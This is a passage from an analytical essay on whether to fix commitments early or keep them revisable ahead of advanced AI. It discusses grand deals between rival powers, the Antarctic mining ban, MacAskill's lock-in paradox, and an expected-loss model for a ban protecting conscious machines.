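Information can still be worth having before an agreement if it helps people produce more or avoid a disaster. Hirshleifer accepted that these gains must be weighed against the lost insurance. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, the gain comes from better investment. *The Two Faces of Information* models people who use news to protect themselves against shocks, even though the news also weakens their ability to insure one another.

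Whether the two countries should wait depends on what they would learn. News about who is winning destroys the chance of a deal, but a better understanding of what the resources are good for could improve its terms. The same few years of AI progress might bring both. One solution, which Moorhouse suggests, is for early deals to cover only who owns the resources. The countries could then decide later how to use them, which would preserve the quasi-option value in each of those decisions.

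### Agreeing too soon

People may commit themselves before they understand what they are giving up, which Moorhouse distinguishes from ordinary regret. A homeowner whose house never burns down has lost money on insurance but made no mistake in buying it. Someone who sells a claim to a galaxy because they can't imagine wanting one may later see that their reasoning was poor even given what they knew. The mistake could be permanent if AI does most of the work and people can no longer earn back what they have lost.

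In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they agreed to sell their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, with little idea of what the deal meant. As a result, a small number of insiders became extremely rich.

Moorhouse proposes several safeguards.

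- People would have to pass a test showing that they understood a deal before they could make it.
- A court, or an AI system chosen in advance, could void a deal that was clearly ill-conceived when the parties made it.
- Nobody could stake more than a fixed fraction of their future resources, perhaps 10 per cent.

The first two need a judge everyone trusts. A test of wisdom could exclude people whose values the examiners disliked, and anyone who lost out under an agreement would have a motive to claim they had misunderstood it. If the judge released too many losers from their agreements, the agreements would no longer insure anyone.

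A cap is simpler and could still preserve most of the benefit. If the two countries agree only that the winner will give the loser 10 per cent of its 10,000 units, the winner keeps 9,000 and the loser has 1,001. At even odds and with logarithmic utility, each country values this as much as a sure 3,000 units. That is less than the 5,000 from an even split, but 30 times the value of the gamble without the agreement, because avoiding near-total loss matters far more than the exact division.

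### People outside the agreement

Moorhouse bases his general case for early deals on consent: everyone involved expects to benefit, and nobody else is hurt. But a deal between two countries to divide the future may well hurt others. In 1494 Spain and Portugal agreed on a line through the Atlantic to divide newly discovered lands between them. The agreement helped them avoid a conflict, but it gave no say to the people who already lived in those lands.

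Moorhouse compares early deals with choices behind a "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what position they will have in it. Their ignorance encourages them to choose rules that are good for everyone. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. The United States and China may not know which of them will win, but both know that they aren't Brazil or a future conscious machine, so they have little reason to protect either.

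He replies that outsiders should still prefer two great powers to one, because a single autocrat could impose one set of values with no escape, while two societies could compete, trade and learn from each other. Commenting on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026), Moorhouse's EA Forum summary of the paper, OscarD worries more about war, threats and a destructive rush for resources between two powers spreading through space. OscarD would prefer the two powers to build one superintelligence together and give each some influence over its moral outlook. Michael Dickens answers that countries able to cooperate that closely should agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad agreement on how to do it safely.

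### Whether the winner would keep its word

An insurer that refuses to pay can be taken to court, but nobody could force a country with a decisive strategic advantage to hand over half of everything. Such a country would also have little to fear from sanctions or a bad reputation. A reader of Forethought's newsletter points out that powerful parties have often broken deals they made when they were weaker.

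Moorhouse therefore looks for ways to stop either side from reaching that position. The two countries could grow in step, watch each other and retaliate against small violations. This works only if each can see what the other is doing and no single violation is decisive. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty similarly limited defences against nuclear weapons so that each side remained vulnerable and neither could safely attack. But a country might develop the crucial technology in secret.

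They could also give AI systems the power to punish violations, including violations by the country that built them, or jointly create an impartial force to uphold the agreement. Each party would need to verify that the systems worked as promised. A joint force would also raise Hanson's worry about powerful central authorities. Moorhouse is unsure whether any of this would work, though he is more hopeful than not.

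An agreement can be worth signing even if it might not hold. If its collapse returned both countries to the original gamble, even a small chance of success would be enough. But if a country that slowed down to honour the deal were certain to lose when its rival cheated, it would have a utility of 3.70 if the deal held and 0 if it failed, compared with 2 from racing. It should then sign only if it thought the deal had at least a 54 per cent chance of holding.

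Private deals have a different problem, which is that courts may not enforce them. If governments auction future resources, people can place money with a third party now and let the winner use it to bid. But if governments give everyone an equal share of the stars, most wealth will arrive after the deal, and Moorhouse notes that common-law courts generally won't enforce a promise to hand over income from an arrangement that doesn't yet exist.

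### Principles instead of terms

In *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, a legal report on agreements made before advanced AI, O'Keefe notes that the prospect of radical change gives people a reason to agree early. But it also makes a good agreement harder to write, because they don't know what the change will involve. Time limits are one response. The Antarctic Treaty, for example, provided for a review after 30 years.

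Owen Cotton-Barratt raises another objection in his reply to finm. If people can build a mechanism wise enough to void bad deals, he asks, why not rely on it for the whole deal? They could fix only the general principles of exchange and trust wiser people to interpret them fairly. He accepts that some useful deals may be possible only early on, but he suspects wise deals would look quite different from anything in Moorhouse's paper.

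On the discussion site LessWrong, a reader of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* disputes that deals must be made "early or never". The reader argues that some agents might work out afterwards what they would have agreed to and pay accordingly, like an insurer that compensates people who never bought a policy. The reader would still accept explicit deals as a fallback. Such deals would be needed because the winners willing to pay without having promised to are also the ones least likely to abuse their victory.

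Cotton-Barratt's proposal requires less of the winner, because both sides would at least have agreed to the principles. But the winner would have a strong incentive to interpret "a fair share" in its own favour, so the agreement would have to name an interpreter that neither side could control. It could also set a minimum share for the loser, such as the 10 per cent in the earlier example, and leave only the rest to interpretation. The countries would then have most of their insurance even if they later disagreed about what was fair.

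## The case for commitments that can be revised

An agreement that guarantees the losing country a tenth of future resources, and leaves an interpreter to divide the rest later, is partly fixed and partly open. People who favour revisable commitments think most good rules should be like this. They argue that there are options between making a rule permanent and leaving the matter open, because rule-makers can also choose how much a rule covers, how long it lasts and how hard it is to change.

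Lawmakers can decide separately how much a commitment covers, how long it lasts and how hard it is to repeal. A parliament could ban all conscious machines for ten years and allow no repeal before then. Or it could ban only creating such machines in order to torture them, set no end date, and let a two-thirds majority repeal the ban at any time. The first ban covers far more, but if it were a mistake, it would expire without anyone having to repeal it.

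### Devices for revision

An expiry date limits how long a mistake can last, even if nobody admits to it. The United States Constitution originally stopped Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and stopped anyone from amending that clause before then. Congress passed a ban in 1807, which took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed. In 1861, by contrast, Congress approved a proposed amendment to protect slavery itself, with no end date.

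But an expiry date gives an advantage to whoever wants the rule gone. In 1994 Congress banned the sale of many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. The ban then lapsed without its opponents having to do anything, because its supporters needed to persuade Congress again and failed.

A scheduled review requires people to reconsider a rule at a set time, but the rule stays in force unless they decide to change it. This guards against mistakes that persist because nobody reopens the question.

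Requiring a supermajority guards against value drift and against narrow majorities that may not last. But it also makes mistakes harder to correct, and a minority that profits from a bad rule can block its repeal. Requiring a delay is more selective, because a long delay makes it harder for people to design a change for their own benefit. Under the Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, for example, a change in the pay of members of Congress can't take effect until after the next election to the House of Representatives, so members can't be sure of receiving a rise they vote for. A long delay also gives opponents time to organise, but it prevents anyone from acting quickly if a rule turns out to be dangerous.

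A floor sets the least people may do and leaves them free to do more. A minimum standard of treatment for conscious machines, for instance, could prevent the worst cruelty even if the people who set it don't know what the best treatment would be.

Founders can also fix a procedure and leave the outcome open, as when a constitution guarantees elections. This guards against their own mistakes about what is best, though a fair vote can still produce a terrible law. Some safeguards on early deals are procedures of this kind, such as a court that can void an ill-conceived deal.

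### A minimum with freedom above it

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, worked out when a floor on savings is the best rule. They consider a person who will learn something useful before deciding how much to save, but who also expects to be tempted to spend too much. Someone who expected only to learn should keep every option, while someone who expected only temptation should fix their savings in advance.

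The person divides a fixed sum between spending now, *c*, and saving for later, *k*. Before choosing, they find out how much they need to spend now. The model represents this need by a number *θ*, which averages 1. In advance, they judge each outcome by

*θU*(*c*) + *W*(*k*),

where *U* and *W* are the values of spending and saving. When the time comes, they act on

*θU*(*c*) + *βW*(*k*).

*β* is at most 1, and a lower *β* means a stronger temptation. If *β* is 0.8, the person gives the future only 80 per cent of the weight they had wanted to give it. Nobody else can observe the person's need, so a contract cannot state the right amount to save for each level of need. The person can only rule out some choices in advance and leave the rest to their tempted self.

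Suppose they have 100 units, *U* and *W* are logarithms, *β* is 0.8, and the need is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. The best rule is then to save at least 44.4 units.

| Need for spending now | Savings wanted in advance | Savings if free to choose | Savings with the best minimum |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 66.7 | 61.5 | 61.5 |
| 0.75 | 57.1 | 51.6 | 51.6 |
| 1.00 | 50.0 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
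| 1.25 | 44.4 | 39.0 | 44.4 |
| 1.50 | 40.0 | 34.8 | 44.4 |

A tempted person with a need of 1 makes the same choice as an untempted person with a need of 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. Someone who wants to spend a moderate amount might therefore have a good reason or might be tempted, so the rule has to allow it. But a tempted person whose need is above 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 wants to spend more than even the greatest possible need, 1.5, could justify. Freedom to spend that much has no value to the person planning in advance, so the rule should remove it.

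The best minimum goes a little further and starts to bind at a need of 1. The average need between 1 and 1.5 is 1.25, and with that need the person would have wanted to save 44.4 units. The minimum makes them save too much when their need is greatest and lets them spend somewhat more than they had wanted when their need is low. They can't correct either fault without making the other worse or giving up some of their freedom to respond to what they learn.

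Amador and colleagues prove that the best rule always includes a minimum if there is an upper limit on how great the need could be. A minimum alone is best only if greater needs don't become rarer too quickly. With a *β* of 0.8, the likelihood of a need must not fall by more than about 6 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in its size, over the range where the person is still free to choose. Otherwise they would do better to also rule out some options in the middle, for example by letting themselves save 50 units or 60 but nothing in between.

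The minimum should be higher when temptation is stronger. If *β* falls to 0.6, the minimum in this example rises to 48.3 units. At 0.5, the minimum is 50 and binds at every level of need, so the person always saves exactly 50.

The same mathematics applies when the disagreement is between different people. Citizens value public services, but a government may value them even more, and only the government knows how badly the country needs them in a given year. A constitution should then cap public spending and let the government choose how much to spend below the cap. The model also fits minimum-schooling laws, where children want more leisure than their parents think wise.

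### Where the model fails for societies

We could compare the founders of a rule to a person planning ahead, and a later generation to the same person facing temptation. Later people will know more about conscious machines than the founders did, but they may also be tempted to profit from mistreating these machines. A minimum standard of treatment would limit that mistreatment while still letting later generations use what they know.

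This comparison assumes that the founders are right. The model uses the preferences a person has in advance as the standard for every rule, which is reasonable for someone who knows they will overspend. But the founders of a constitution have no such authority over their descendants. If later people care less about something than the founders did, it may be because they have learned more about morality, and the minimum would then protect the founders' mistake. The model's two selves also agree about how great the need is and disagree only about how much the future matters, whereas two generations might disagree about which beings matter at all.

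In the model, temptation always pushes in the same direction, so it is obvious which side needs a limit. But later generations could go wrong in either direction, by mistreating machines or by protecting them so much that humans suffer.

The best rule also depends on whether need has an upper limit. Amador and colleagues give an example with no limit, where the best rule is complete freedom if extreme needs are common enough and no freedom if they are rare enough. Founders can rarely say how bad a future emergency could be, so they may not know which rule suits them.

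In an earlier version of the paper, Amador and colleagues extended their results to many periods, but only for needs that are independent from one period to the next. Halac and Yared model a government with a similar bias that faces persistent shocks, which is more realistic for societies. If scientists discover that a common kind of machine can suffer, that will still be true next year. A minimum that suited the first generation may then be wrong for every later one, which is a reason to combine a minimum with a review.

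Finally, a saver can put money in an account that an outside institution keeps locked until retirement, but no such institution exists for humanity as a whole.

We therefore can't use the formula to calculate how strict a permanent rule should be, but part of the reasoning behind it still applies. It is worth leaving later people free to do something if they might learn a good reason to do it. A permanent ban is easiest to defend when nothing they could learn would justify the act, as with creating minds in order to torture them.

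### The Antarctic agreements

Twelve governments, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union, signed *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) during the Cold War. It declares that it is in everyone's interest to use Antarctica only for peaceful purposes "forever". The treaty bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions there, and lets the governments that run the system inspect one another's stations at any time. It leaves open who owns the continent. Countries with territorial claims keep them, other countries need not recognise them, and nobody can make or enlarge a claim while the treaty is in force. The signatories could agree on so much partly because they postponed the question of ownership, which divided them most.

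The treaty has no rule about mining. In 1988 its members adopted the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, which would have allowed mining under controls. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*, Prime Minister Bob Hawke announced in May 1989 that Australia would not sign the convention, and France soon joined Australia in proposing a ban instead. In October 1991 the treaty's members adopted the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, known as the Madrid Protocol, which prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research.

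Blay notes the irony that a ban on mining grew out of a 1988 convention that permitted it. The governments reversed their position in about three years. If the convention had already been in force and any member could have vetoed a change to it, a ban would have been much harder to achieve.

Both agreements give the main powers to consultative parties, which are the twelve original signatories and other countries that do substantial research in Antarctica. There were 26 consultative parties when the Protocol was adopted.

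| | Antarctic Treaty | Madrid Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| **In force from** | 23 June 1961 | 14 January 1998 |
| **Change at any time** | All consultative parties must agree and ratify | The same |
| **Review conference** | After 30 years, if any consultative party requests it | After 50 years, if any consultative party requests it |
| **Votes to adopt a change at the conference** | A majority of those present, including a majority of consultative parties | A majority of all parties, including three-quarters of the 26 |
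| **Ratification before that change takes effect** | All consultative parties | Three-quarters of consultative parties, including all 26 |
| **Exit if the change stalls** | After 2 years, with 2 years' notice | After 3 years, with 2 years' notice |

The mining ban has no expiry date. From 2048 a conference can be requested, but the rules that then apply are less permissive than they look. All 26 of the older consultative parties would still have to ratify any change, so each keeps a veto. Three-quarters of all consultative parties would also have to ratify it, but that requirement would add nothing, because those 26 made up about 90 per cent of the 29 parties in 2016. Only the three newer parties would lose their veto.

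Anyone who wants to lift the ban must also propose a binding legal system for deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what conditions. This requirement guards against repealing a protection with no agreement on what should replace it, an error that the other devices don't address.

The weakest point is the exit provision. Under a draft from April 1991, every consultative party would have had to agree to any change. The United States insisted on a looser rule, and under the final text a country can leave the Protocol if a review conference adopts a change to the ban and the change does not take effect. No country could leave this way before about 2053. At least 20 of the 26 would first have to vote for a change, so any seven of them could block the exit.

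The Protocol's annexes, which contain the detailed rules on matters such as waste and wildlife, are easier to amend because the consultative parties can change them by agreement at their regular meetings. But requiring wide agreement can also block better protection. Governments finished an annex on liability for environmental emergencies in 2005, and according to the Australian Antarctic Program it had still not taken effect, because every country that was a consultative party at that time must accept it.

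The ban has held so far. Maritime Professional's *ATCM Reaffirm Commitment to Ban on Mining in Antarctic* (2016) reports that the consultative parties unanimously promised to keep it, in a resolution that the United States initiated. This is encouraging, but mining under the Antarctic ice would be extremely expensive, so they have given up little by keeping the promise. Nobody knows whether the ban would hold if a valuable deposit became easy to reach.

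### The lock-in paradox

The mining ban settles only one political question, whereas MacAskill's lock-in paradox concerns the institutions that allow people to change anything at all. In a passage quoted in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he argues that people have to make some institutions and ideas permanent to prevent a far more complete lock-in of values.

MacAskill's reason is that a world without such rules would not stay open. Cultures gain power by conquering others, attracting migrants, adapting better to new environments or having more children, and a dominant culture tends to entrench itself. Without limits on this competition, the ideologies best at building military power and eliminating rivals would eventually suppress all the others. He sees no reason to think those ideologies would be morally better. He thinks moral views improve mainly through reason, reflection and empathy,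 so he would protect free speech in particular.

A constitution that stops any majority from abolishing elections gives each generation slightly less power but lets its successors keep much more. Letting a majority do anything seems to give people the greatest possible freedom, but a single majority in one bad year could then cancel all future elections and end that freedom for everyone who came later.

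This suggests that the rules needing the strongest protection are those that people could not restore after repealing them by mistake. If a parliament wrongly cuts a tax, the next one can raise it again, but if it abolishes elections, there may be no next parliament to restore them. The mining ban falls between these cases, because governments could reinstate the ban but could not restore a landscape that had already been mined.

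The rule for amending a guarantee needs to be as hard to change as the guarantee itself. Suppose that repealing a guarantee of free speech takes three-quarters of the votes, but changing that requirement takes only a simple majority. A simple majority could then abolish the requirement and then the guarantee.

Procedures are not neutral, however. Free speech and free migration suit people who think moral questions are still open, and may threaten a community that believes it already has the answers. Hanson suspects that many people who want to regulate competition between values think they know which values are best and fear those values would lose, though he accepts that MacAskill is less sure of himself. Even so, anyone who drew up a long list of permanent institutions would probably include some of their own politics, which is a good reason to keep the list short.

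Forethought's viatopia has the same tension, because it must keep many futures possible yet be hard to overturn. How hard it needs to be to overturn depends on who might try and how far people can trust whoever enforces the arrangements.

### Revision and capture

People who want to make protections permanent early object that an amendment procedure wiser people can use to correct a rule can also be used by selfish or hostile people to destroy it.

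A permanent rule can still be undermined, because someone has to interpret it. Rulers who can't repeal a ban on mistreating conscious machines might appoint judges who will decide that the machines aren't conscious. An attempt to amend the ban would at least be public, and opponents of the change would know what they had to defeat.

Even so, flexible agreements favor whoever is strongest when they are revised. A country with a decisive strategic advantage could reopen one and dictate new terms. Where such an imbalance is likely, fixed minimum terms are safer than a promise to renegotiate, provided that someone can enforce them.

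Frequent reviews also give a rule's opponents more chances to take control of one. If they have an independent 5 per cent chance of controlling each review, and reviews take place every five years, the chance that they will control at least one in fifty years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Frequent reviews also give people more chances to repair the damage, but some damage can't be repaired. This is a reason to make a rule easier to tighten than to loosen when loosening it could do irreversible harm, and easier to loosen when the greater danger is a ban that nobody could ever lift.

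A supermajority requirement keeps out bad changes only if they attract less support than good ones. That is likely when the people a change would harm can vote against it. In Antarctica, each of the 26 countries can defend its own interests. But future people can't vote, and conscious machines may not be able to either. If nearly every voter profited from repealing a protection for them, a three-quarters majority would be easy to find. Voting rules may therefore work least well for the protections that most need to be hard to amend. Supporters of those protections would have to rely on something else, such as a guardian with the power to veto a repeal on behalf of those who can't vote.

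### Approaching deadlines

A fixed expiry date can do harm before it arrives by giving people a reason to hurry. The Constitution protected the transatlantic slave trade from a federal ban only until 1808. South Carolina had closed its ports to the trade, but it reopened them at the end of 1803, knowing that Congress could soon ban it. Traders brought in tens of thousands of enslaved people before the federal ban took effect.

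Developers who expected a ban on conscious machines to start in five years might build as many as they could before it began. If they expected an existing ban to expire, they might spend its last years preparing to build and lobbying against renewal. Temporary powers carry a similar risk, since leaders may use a ten-year term to secure another twenty years in power.

Even a date that changes very little can unsettle people. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* (2016) reports that governments at the 2016 meeting noted a widespread belief that the mining ban would expire in 2048. They had to correct it again in 2023, according to Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting*, which adds that a ban without an expiry date can still come under pressure. A government that expected others to start mining in 2048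 might begin looking for minerals under cover of the research exemption, and its rivals might feel they had to do the same.

The designers of a rule can reduce this danger by having it continue unless people agree to change it, as the mining ban does. Nobody then gains simply by letting time run out. They can also tie the review to an event instead of a date. For example, a ban on conscious machines might come up for review once scientists had a reliable test for suffering. Developers would then have a reason to pay for the research, but also to declare success too early, so the designers would have to name someone who didn't depend on the developers' money to judge whether the test was reliable.

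## Weighing delay against early protection in one model

A small model can show how much of the disagreement between the four positions is about probabilities. It compares permanent protection, revisable protection and waiting on the same terms. The model is only an illustration, since its numbers are invented and it includes one later decision instead of many.

Suppose a government is considering a ban on using conscious machines for dangerous work. The ban is right if the machines would suffer, and wrong if it would prevent lives they would have enjoyed. The government's credence that the ban is right is *p*. If it makes a mistaken ban permanent, the loss is *C*. If society ends up without a ban that was right, the loss is *D*. A correct decision loses nothing, and the best option has the lowest expected loss.

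If the government leaves the matter open, there is a probability *q* that the decision will reach people who are well informed, want to do what is right and still have the power to do it. They judge correctly with probability *r*. With probability 1 − *q*, society permanently loses the chance to ban the machines, perhaps because whole industries have come to depend on them.

### How likely the chance is to disappear

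Making the ban permanent goes wrong only if the ban is a mistake, so its expected loss is

(1 − *p*)*C*.

Waiting can go wrong in two ways. Good deciders may misjudge the matter, or the decision may never reach them. The expected loss is

*q*(1 − *r*)[*pD* + (1 − *p*)*C*] + (1 − *q*)*pD*.

If *q* and *r* are both 1, waiting loses nothing. This is the assumption behind the economists' argument for waiting, except that they also count what people give up during the delay. If later deciders never make mistakes but may not get the chance to decide, the government should fix the ban now when

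1 − *q* > (1 − *p*)*C* ÷ *pD*.

The left side is the chance that the decision never reaches good deciders. The table shows how high that chance must be before making the ban permanent is better than waiting, if *C* is 50 and *D* is 100.

| Credence that the ban is right | Loss from fixing it | Chance needed if later deciders are always correct | Chance needed if they are correct 90% of the time |
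|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.125 | 0.014 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 0.056 | None: fixing is always better |

A government that is fairly confident in the ban doesn't have to be very pessimistic about later people to prefer making it permanent now. With a credence of 0.9 and infallible successors, a one-in-eighteen chance of losing the opportunity is enough to justify acting now. But if its credence is below one-third, it should never make the ban permanent, because the ban is probably wrong, and being stuck with it would be worse than losing it for certain.

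The last column shows how much the case for waiting depends on good judgement. With a credence of 0.6, the expected loss from waiting is 60 − *q*(80*r* − 20). If *r* is 0.75 or less, this loss is at least 20, so fixing the ban is at least as good as waiting, even if the decision is certain to reach well-meaning people.

Traeger showed that learning can be valuable even when waiting is the wrong choice. If *q* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.9, waiting loses 40 without learning and 34 with it, but making the ban permanent loses only 20.

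### What *q* has to include

*Extinction risk reduction has little option value* argues, as do Brauner and Grosse-Holz, that several things have to go right before a decision reaches good deciders, who need both the will and the ability to change course. For the ban, suppose later people must care about the machines, be able to agree on a law and still have the power to enforce it. If each condition has an independent 90 per cent chance of being met, *q* is 0.9³, or about 0.73. With a credence of 0.6 and 90 per cent accuracy, waiting is better than a permanent ban only if *q* is above 0.77. Someone could therefore be optimistic about each condition and still have reason to make the ban permanent. But the conditions probably aren't independent. People who care about the machines are more likely to agree on a law to protect them, which would make *q* higher than 0.73.

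A commenter on *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* says the argument for keeping options open works best when the person deciding now will also decide later, although even that person can become selfish or lose their ideals.

But people don't need to share all our aims to decide well. Brauner and Grosse-Holz imagine that we care about only one thing, while our descendants care equally about that and two other things. We might still get more of what we want by letting them decide, because they would know so much more about the universe. Anyone estimating *q* should therefore ask whether later people would choose better, by our standards, than we would.

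### Adding a revisable protection

The government could also impose a ban that later people can amend. Suppose they lift it with probability 0.7 if it is mistaken and wrongly weaken it beyond repair with probability 0.1 if it is right. With a credence of 0.6, its expected loss is

(0.4 × 50 × 0.3) + (0.6 × 100 × 0.1) = 6 + 6 = 12.

A permanent ban loses 20. If later deciders are correct 90 per cent of the time, waiting loses 60 − 52*q*, so it is the best of the three options only if *q* is above about 0.92.

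The revisable ban is better than the permanent one because it removes most of the harm of a mistake and adds only a small risk of losing a good protection. The permanent ban would be better if the chance of wrongly losing a good protection were above about 23 per cent, or if the government's credence were above about 0.78. With a credence that high, there would be few mistakes for later people to correct. At a credence of 0.8, the permanent ban loses 10 and the revisable one loses 11.

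This calculation holds the chances of revision fixed while *q* changes, which can't be quite right, because the people who would decide after a delay are also those who would revise the ban. Suppose good deciders who think the ban is mistaken manage to lift it 90 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the amendment procedure stops most attempts by careless or selfish people, so that when they are in charge they lift the ban only 20 per cent of the time, whether or not the ban is right. The expected loss from a revisable ban is then 28 − 18.8*q*.

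| Chance of reaching good deciders (*q*) | Permanent ban | Revisable ban | Waiting |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.30 | **20.0** | 22.4 | 44.4 |
| 0.50 | 20.0 | **18.6** | 34.0 |
| 0.80 | 20.0 | **13.0** | 18.4 |
| 0.95 | 20.0 | **10.1** | 10.6 |
| 1.00 | 20.0 | 9.2 | **8.0** |

The permanent ban is now best if *q* is below about 0.43, and waiting is best if it is above about 0.96. The revisable ban is best in between, a range that depends on the procedure stopping bad changes much more often than good ones. If careless or selfish people could remove the ban as easily as good deciders could, the revisable ban would lose much of its advantage.

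Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, found that being able to reverse a policy can change the best time to adopt it. In his example, a government can spend $2 billion to end emissions of a pollutant now, or wait ten years to learn whether each ton in the environment does $10 or $30 of harm a year. Acting now has a net present value of $0.5 billion, but waiting is worth $87 million more. If the government could recover 90 per cent of the cost by cancelling the policy after learning that the harm was only $10, acting now would be worth $98 million more than waiting.

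If the government could recover less than 62.5 per cent, it would do better to keep the policy even after good news, so the option to cancel was worth nothing. The right to amend a ban is also worthless if using it costs more than it saves. Pindyck also expects firms to delay some investment in cleaner equipment if they know the government may soon reverse the policy, much as developers might prepare for a ban to expire.

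### Protections that might not last

So far, a permanent ban has always lasted. Suppose instead that it may collapse, and that its collapse simply returns the matter to the open state. Fixing the ban loses 20 if it lasts, and waiting loses 34 when *q* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.9. If the ban has a 50 per cent chance of collapsing, its expected loss is

(0.5 × 20) + (0.5 × 34) = 27.

This is still better than waiting, but the advantage has fallen from 14 to 7. In general, we multiply the advantage by the chance that the ban lasts. Doubts about whether a protection will last therefore make it less important to lock it in now, but they can't make waiting the better choice.

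They can if passing and enforcing the ban has its own cost. If the government has to spend 5 on this, the ban needs at least a 36 per cent chance of lasting to be worthwhile.

Failure might also leave people worse off than if they had never tried. For example, an unpopular ban could provoke a backlash that leaves the machines with fewer defenders. If a collapse reduced *q* from 0.5 to 0.3, the loss afterwards would be 44.4 instead of 34. Fixing the ban would then be better only if its chance of collapsing was below about 57 per cent.

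### What each position stresses

The four positions can accept the same formulas and still reach different conclusions, because they emphasise different inputs.

| Position | What its supporters stress |
|---|---|
| Keep options open | *p* should be modest, because past generations were confident and wrong, and *r* could become very high |
| Fix protections early | *q* is low, especially when people need the protection, and *D* is very large |
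| Bind rivals under shared ignorance | *q* falls as rivals learn who is ahead |
| Make commitments revisable | Later people can lift mistaken rules without making good ones easy to remove |

Overconfidence is a serious danger for anyone who wants to make protections permanent early. Suppose a government has a credence of 0.9 that its ban is right, *q* is 0.8 and *r* is 0.9. At that credence, the expected loss is 5 from a permanent ban and 25.6 from waiting. If the evidence justifies a credence of only 0.5, the expected loss is 25 from a permanent ban and 16 from waiting.

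For people who favour binding agreements, the important question is how much an improvement in judgement is worth if the chance to agree is disappearing. With a credence of 0.6, raising *r* from 0.9 to 1 makes up for a fall in *q* from 0.90 to as low as 0.78. Two rivals who expect to understand the issue perfectly in ten years should still agree now if they think one of them will probably have won by then.

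### What the model leaves out

The model puts both errors on a single scale, and the answer depends heavily on their relative sizes. With a credence of 0.6 and infallible successors, making the ban permanent is better if there is more than a 33 per cent chance that the decision will never reach them. That threshold would be 67 per cent if *C* were 100 instead of 50, and 7 per cent if *C* were 10. A total utilitarian might choose the higher value of *C*, and someone who puts suffering first might choose the lower one. In a moral dispute, *D* may come from the theory that favours the ban and *C* from the theory that opposes it, and the two theories may have no common unit.

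The model also assumes that the chance of good deciders appearing, *q*, is the same whether or not the ban is right, although those who would fix protections early expect good deciders to be rarer when it is right. With a credence of 0.6 that the ban is right and 90 per cent accuracy, waiting loses 18.4 if *q* is 0.80 in both cases. If *q* is 0.70 when the ban is right and 0.95 when it is wrong, the average is still 0.80, but waiting loses 24.1, more than the 20 lost with a permanent ban.

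The model also omits harm during the delay. If machines would suffer a loss of 10 in that time, but only if the ban was right, the expected loss from waiting would rise by 6, to at least 14. The revisable ban, with an expected loss of 12, would then be better even if *q* were 1.

As with the new voting system, people may have to try something to learn about it. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) considers a regulator who can discover AI's harms only by letting people use it. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but has a 0.6 probability of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 2 in each period. The first period has an expected value of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. Widespread use reveals whether AI is harmful, and the regulator can then withdraw it if it is, so the second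 period has an expected value of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Ignoring discounting, adopting AI has an expected value of 0.2 overall, even though it is more likely than not to be harmful.

If nobody could withdraw AI once it was adopted, adopting it everywhere would be worth −0.4. But Gans finds that starting with partial adoption can still be best, even when the expected damage slightly exceeds the benefit. He contrasts this with work by Acemoglu and Lensman, who assume that people learn over time whether or not they adopt AI, which makes delay more attractive.

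In the model of the ban, a trial might raise *r*. If *q* is 0.9, raising *r* from 0.7 to 0.9 reduces the loss due to waiting from 27.6 to 13.2. Waiting with a trial would then be better than waiting without one if the trial's own expected harm were below 14.4, and better than a permanent ban if that harm were below 6.8. A ban that also forbids experiments prevents this kind of learning, as does a delay during which nobody may try anything.

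Finally, people may disagree about every input. Suppose an optimist puts *q* and *r* at 0.95, while a pessimist puts *q* at 0.5 and *r* at 0.9. With a credence of 0.6, waiting loses 6.8 by the optimist's estimate and 34 by the pessimist's. If both accept that a revisable ban loses 12, it is the pessimist's first choice and the optimist's second, so they might settle on it. But if the pessimist thinks a good ban has a 50 per cent chance of being wrongly removed, the pessimist's estimate of the loss from a revisable ban rises to 36, which is worse than waiting.

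In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model a similar disagreement between AI developers and the public. The developers are more optimistic about the risks, and the regulator can't observe their beliefs, so it doesn't know what tax would make them test and release their systems as the public would want. In their model, the best policy is for the regulator to either allow an immediate release or require a trial with a limited number of users. After a trial, the regulator decides whether the developer may release the system widely or must withdraw it. They compare such trials to Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

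This works without the developers' agreement because the regulator acts on the public's beliefs and can refuse permission. It would be harder to use for a moral question that divided the public. A trial might show that conscious machines suffer when they do dangerous work, but people could still disagree about whether the good parts of the machines' lives made up for the suffering.

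## How much moral learning to expect

Waiting can help settle a purely moral disagreement only if people learn something about morality itself. They can't know in advance what they would learn, but they can work out what it would be worth, and they have some evidence about how much learning to expect.

### What moral information is worth

In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord value moral learning the way decision theorists value a weather forecast, by how much better a person can expect to choose with the information than without it. They define moral information as anything that should change someone's credence in a fundamental moral claim, such as an argument, an experience or an intuition.

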